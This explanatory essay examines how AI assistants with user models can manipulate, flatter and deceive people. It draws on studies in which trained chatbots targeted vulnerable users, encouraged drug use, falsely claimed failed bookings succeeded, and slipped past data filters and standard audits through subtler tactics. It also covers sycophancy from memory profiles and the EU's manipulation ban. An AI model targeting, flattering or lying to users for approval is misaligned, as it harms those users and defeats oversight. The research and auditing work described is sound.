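Maya's assistant can misuse what it knows about her without telling anyone else. Suppose the company behind it earns a commission on a meal plan for people with diabetes. The assistant could compare the plan's price with what Maya spends on food now. It could remind her about the plan every Friday because she asked it to. Or it could manipulate her by recommending the plan on the evening after a blood test, when it predicts she will be too worried to compare prices.

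The price comparison is persuasion, because it gives Maya reasons she can check. The reminder gives her no reasons, but it is welcome influence because she chose it. Recommending the plan when she is worried is manipulation, which means influencing people by getting around their judgement in a way they would reject if they understood it. Philosophers disagree about the exact definition, but under this one, a message can be manipulative even if every word is true and nobody intends to manipulate. For example, an assistant trained with rewards for sales could learn by trial and error to recommend the plan on evenings when Maya is worried.

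### Choosing the reply that wins approval

An assistant that can predict how someone will respond to each possible message can pick the one most likely to get the response that its training rewards:

chosen message = the m that maximizes P(rewarded response | m, user model)

CToM does something similar when it revises a draft that it predicts the user will dislike. This helps the user if the draft is bad, but not if the draft contains an unwelcome truth.

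Suppose Leo asks an assistant whether his grant application is ready, but its budget has a serious gap. The assistant can praise the application or point out the gap. Leo wants reassurance, while most users would rather hear about problems.

| Reply | Chance that Leo approves | Chance that a typical user approves | Chance of getting the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 90% | 70% | 20% |
| Criticism | 60% | 85% | 50% |

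An assistant that maximizes approval will praise Leo's grant application, while one that serves his goal will criticize it, which raises his chance of getting the grant from 20% to 50%.

Now suppose that only 2% of users are like Leo.

| Policy | Average approval | Leo's chance of getting the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Praise everyone | 70.4% | 20% |
| Criticize everyone | 84.5% | 50% |
| Praise only users like Leo | 85.1% | 20% |

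Without a user model, the assistant can't tell Leo from anyone else, so it gets the most approval by criticizing everyone, which benefits Leo. With a user model, it can gain another 0.6 points of approval by misleading him. A developer who checked only average approval would see a small improvement.

### Training on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues observed this effect in simulation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs up and thumbs down ratings from users played by language models. After each round of conversations, training made the kinds of reply that users approved of more likely and the others less likely.

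In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Some of them rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. Even when only 2% of users did this, the chatbot learned to recognize and encourage them, while still giving the others appropriate advice. The background descriptions of the users who rewarded encouragement hinted that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot, but the effect also appeared without such hints.

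In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give a thumbs down when the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot learned to say it had made the booking.

The researchers decided how the simulated users would respond, so the experiment doesn't show how many real people would reward such replies. It does show that ordinary training can teach a model to find such people if they exist. Harmful behaviour also emerged in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

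Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to exploit, because the model usually knows nothing about the individual rater. Standard RLHF uses a single score function, which serves users with unusual preferences poorly but also prevents the model from learning which tactics work on which rater.

### Whether assistance games remove the incentive to deceive

Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as a way to avoid RLHF's incentive to deceive. In the failed booking example, they are right if the reward depends on whether the user has a ticket, as it does in an assistance game, because a false confirmation then gets no reward. If the reward is the user's rating instead, the assistant can get a thumbs up by lying, as long as the user gives the rating before discovering that there is no ticket.

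However, a developer who applies the idea to a chatbot usually has to replace the true goal with a judge's verdict. A judge given a summary of the user's task, as in Suh and colleagues' study, can recognize an answer to the wrong question, but it can't tell that the booking failed if it sees only the conversation. The assistant then has a reason to deceive the judge as well as the user.

A wrong model of the user also weakens the guarantee. Suppose the model assumes that people stop objecting once they have what they want. An assistant could then keep recommending an expensive hotel until the user gives in, and treat this as evidence that the user wanted that hotel all along.

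An assistant that pursues the user's true goal and has a perfect model of the user can still have a reason to deceive them. If Leo tends to finish things late, telling him that a grant application due on Wednesday is due on Monday might improve his chance of getting the grant. An assistance game discourages this lie only if the goal includes Leo's wish to hear the truth. Assistance games remove the incentive to deceive people for their approval, but not every incentive to deceive them.

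### When the assistant can change what people want

Assistance games also usually assume that the person's goal stays the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries about health makes her more satisfied than encouraging good habits. Alice eventually eats fast food without guilt and approves of how the assistant changed her, though her earlier self would have been horrified.

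Carroll and colleagues add up the value of everything the assistant does:

value = Σ R(state, action; θ)

The sum runs over all turns, and θ stands for whatever shapes the person's judgement at a given time, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Since the assistant's actions can change θ, the designer must decide which value of θ to use when evaluating each turn.

In the paper's main example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob currently values this at −100 per turn, but as a believer he would value it at +100. If Bob judges each turn by his preferences at the time, three turns are worth −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and the best policy is to convert him. If only his final preferences count, converting him is the best policy even with a single turn. If only his initial preferences count, the assistant leaves him alone. But if Bob had started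 as a believer, counting only his initial preferences would lead the assistant to keep him one, and to convert him again if he changed his mind.

The table covers all eight answers that Carroll and colleagues compare.

| Whose judgement counts | Where it fails |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards turning people into someone easier to please |
| The person at the end | Ignores all the earlier objections |
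| The person at the start | Locks in early views and can make the person miserable later |
| The person as they would have become without the assistant | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| The person at each moment, if the assistant leaves the natural course of their preferences unchanged | Often allows the assistant to do nothing at all |
| The person now, ignoring the future | Still rewards tricks that work at once, such as clickbait |
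| One version chosen as the right one | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing its wishes can still change the person |
| Every version the person could become, none of whom may end up worse off than without the assistant | Often allows the assistant to do nothing at all |

The third answer can make someone miserable because people sometimes want things they will hate. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike a poet's life. An assistant that served only his initial ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

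No formula of this kind can separate manipulation from welcome influence. Suppose the assistant gets Bob to practise the piano, which he dislikes at first and later loves. The numbers could be the same as for the conspiracy theories, yet many people would be glad of the change. Manipulation differs from welcome influence in how the assistant changes Bob and whether he can judge what is happening, neither of which is in the formula.

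Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people help each other acceptably without a general theory of changing selves. Alice could also settle part of the problem in advance, for example by telling the assistant to wait a day before obeying a change of mind. The delay would protect her from a sudden craving but not from months of gentle reassurance.

### How much personal information adds to persuasion

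In experiments so far, giving an AI personal information has made it only slightly more persuasive, if at all. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate a social or political question online for about ten minutes against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. The table shows the change in the odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate, relative to debating a human who had no such facts.

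| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with personal information | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with personal information | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

Only the last result is statistically significant. It shows that GPT-4 with personal information was more persuasive than people were, but not that the information was the reason. To test that, we have to compare GPT-4 with and without the information. The estimated difference in odds is 48.7%, but the interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%. The paper originally reported this difference as significant, with p = 0.04. The 2026 *Author Correction* traced that p-value to a calculation error and replaced it with 0.07.

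*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, had 19 language models try to change the opinions of 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Using personal information about participants increased the effect by 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method of using it added more than 1 point. Telling the model to use plenty of facts and evidence increased the effect by 2.29 points more than telling it only to be as persuasive as possible.

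Hackenburg and colleagues also built the mechanism from Leo's example. They trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change the participant's mind. At each turn, the system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change it most. This added 2.32 points for two open Llama models but only about 0.63 for commercial models, whose replies may have varied less. The Llama models' share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 points.

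The reward model had access to the conversation so far, in which participants revealed a good deal about what they thought, so the system could respond to the individual even without a profile. The 0.43 points measure what extra information about a person adds to a conversation with them. The total value of understanding that person could be larger.

The small effect is also specific to political arguments with a stranger. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts had earlier found no advantage from tailoring GPT-4's political messages to people's attributes, but they warned in their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that this might be a lower bound. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, argues that researchers should ask which kinds of personalization work and by how much, since a system with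 personal information has more options than one without. None of these experiments tested an assistant that had interacted with someone for a year and could choose when to speak. An assistant that recommends a meal plan also needs to change only one decision on one evening.

### Memory and flattery

Flattery is an easy way to win approval, and an assistant can use a user model to work out what each person would like to hear. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real chatbot conversations from 38 students. They then asked five models for advice about ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts. Other Reddit users had judged each poster to be in the wrong. The researchers counted a reply as flattering if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

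Each model answered without context, with a student's conversations, and with a memory profile condensed from them. The table shows the share of flattering replies without context and the estimated change, in percentage points, with each kind of context.

| Model | No context | With conversations | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
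| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the models, a short profile increased flattery much more than the conversations it was based on did. This may be partly because the profile came with an instruction to personalize the reply.

In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Writer suggest another reason. They tested three commercial memory systems on simulated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken view, and measured how often a model that had answered correctly without any context switched to the user's mistaken answer. On moral questions with a widely accepted answer, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time with the whole conversation and 18.1% to 41.2% of the time with only stored memories. On science questions, the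 rate rose from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%.

The memory systems tended to store the user's claim without the assistant's objection to it. With Mem0, the system behind the 41.2%, the rate of flattery was almost the same whether the assistant had supported or criticized the user's view. But when the user admitted the mistake, Mem0's rate across the tested models fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. The flattery therefore comes partly from incomplete records, which developers can fix without changing the model's own tendency to flatter. Bensal and colleagues report that including the assistant's side of the conversation, or summarizing the history, substantially reduced the problem without harming factual recall.

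Newer models vary widely in how much a profile of the user makes them agree when they shouldn't. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with 3,298 messages that invited undeserved agreement. Placing a profile of the simulated user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the models were responding to who the user was, not just to having a profile.

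A more accurate user model can also make the problem worse. When Jain and colleagues asked AI models to explain political issues, the models reflected a student's views more closely only if they had inferred those views correctly.

But warmth and agreement don't always go together. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) reports that personalized replies to open-ended requests for advice offered more emotional support but accepted the user's framing of the problem less often. These studies measured what the models wrote, not whether flattery changed what users did afterward.

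### What safeguards can do

Rewarding outcomes instead of approval would fix Leo's case, because criticism makes the grant more likely. But the result may take months and depend on much besides the assistant's advice, and many requests, such as how to handle a quarrel, have no agreed measure of success. Training an assistant to look further ahead also has mixed effects. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored training its recommender over longer periods partly to avoid clickbait, which attracts clicks now but reduces trust later. But a longer period also gives slow influence more time to succeed, as it did with Bob.

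A designer could limit how far an assistant may change its user's preferences, but would need to know how those preferences would have changed without the assistant. A randomized trial of the assistant's memory could provide an estimate. A strict limit would also prevent a tutor from getting a student to enjoy mathematics. Limiting only changes that benefit the company behind the assistant, such as a growing taste for products it earns commission on, would be more practical.

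Filtering the training data only partly worked for Williams and colleagues. When a second model removed harmful conversations about bookings, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of their trips, a tactic that is harder to detect. For example, it mentioned the weather. In the therapy setting, adding standard safety data hardly reduced the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training data.

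Ordinary audits can miss the problem. The chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored the same on public tests of flattery and toxicity as it had before training, because the tests contained nothing that identified those users. An auditor could instead send the same request with different user profiles and compare the replies. The tone may reasonably change, but the facts and warnings should stay the same. An explicit user model makes this easy, because the auditor can change "wants reassurance" to "wants criticism" in Leo's profile and check whether the reply now mentions the gap in the budget.

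Showing users the reasons for a message could also help, since manipulation depends on people not understanding it. Maya would probably be suspicious of a recommendation labelled "shown tonight because you had a blood test today". But the label has to come from a record of what the system used, not from the model's own explanation. When Williams and colleagues let their chatbot reason in private notes, it almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, which might have reassured anyone who read the notes.

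### The EU's ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique also leads people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It has been in force since 2 February 2025, and companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

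These conditions exclude a lot of everyday manipulation. A chatbot that encourages someone to take drugs could well meet them, but a lost grant or an overpriced meal plan might not count as significant harm. Article 5 also bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. That list does not include gullibility or dependence on a chatbot, although the chatbot in the therapy experiment targeted people with these vulnerabilities.

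The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, added two paragraphs to Article 5, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the new prohibition concerns sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material. "Manipulation" there means altering an image, so the addition does not cover assistants that manipulate their users' decisions.

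A regulator would also struggle to prove that Maya would not have bought the meal plan anyway. An effect on sales across thousands of customers would be easier to prove. The regulator could compare purchase rates when the assistant used its user model to time the offer with rates when the offer came on a random evening.
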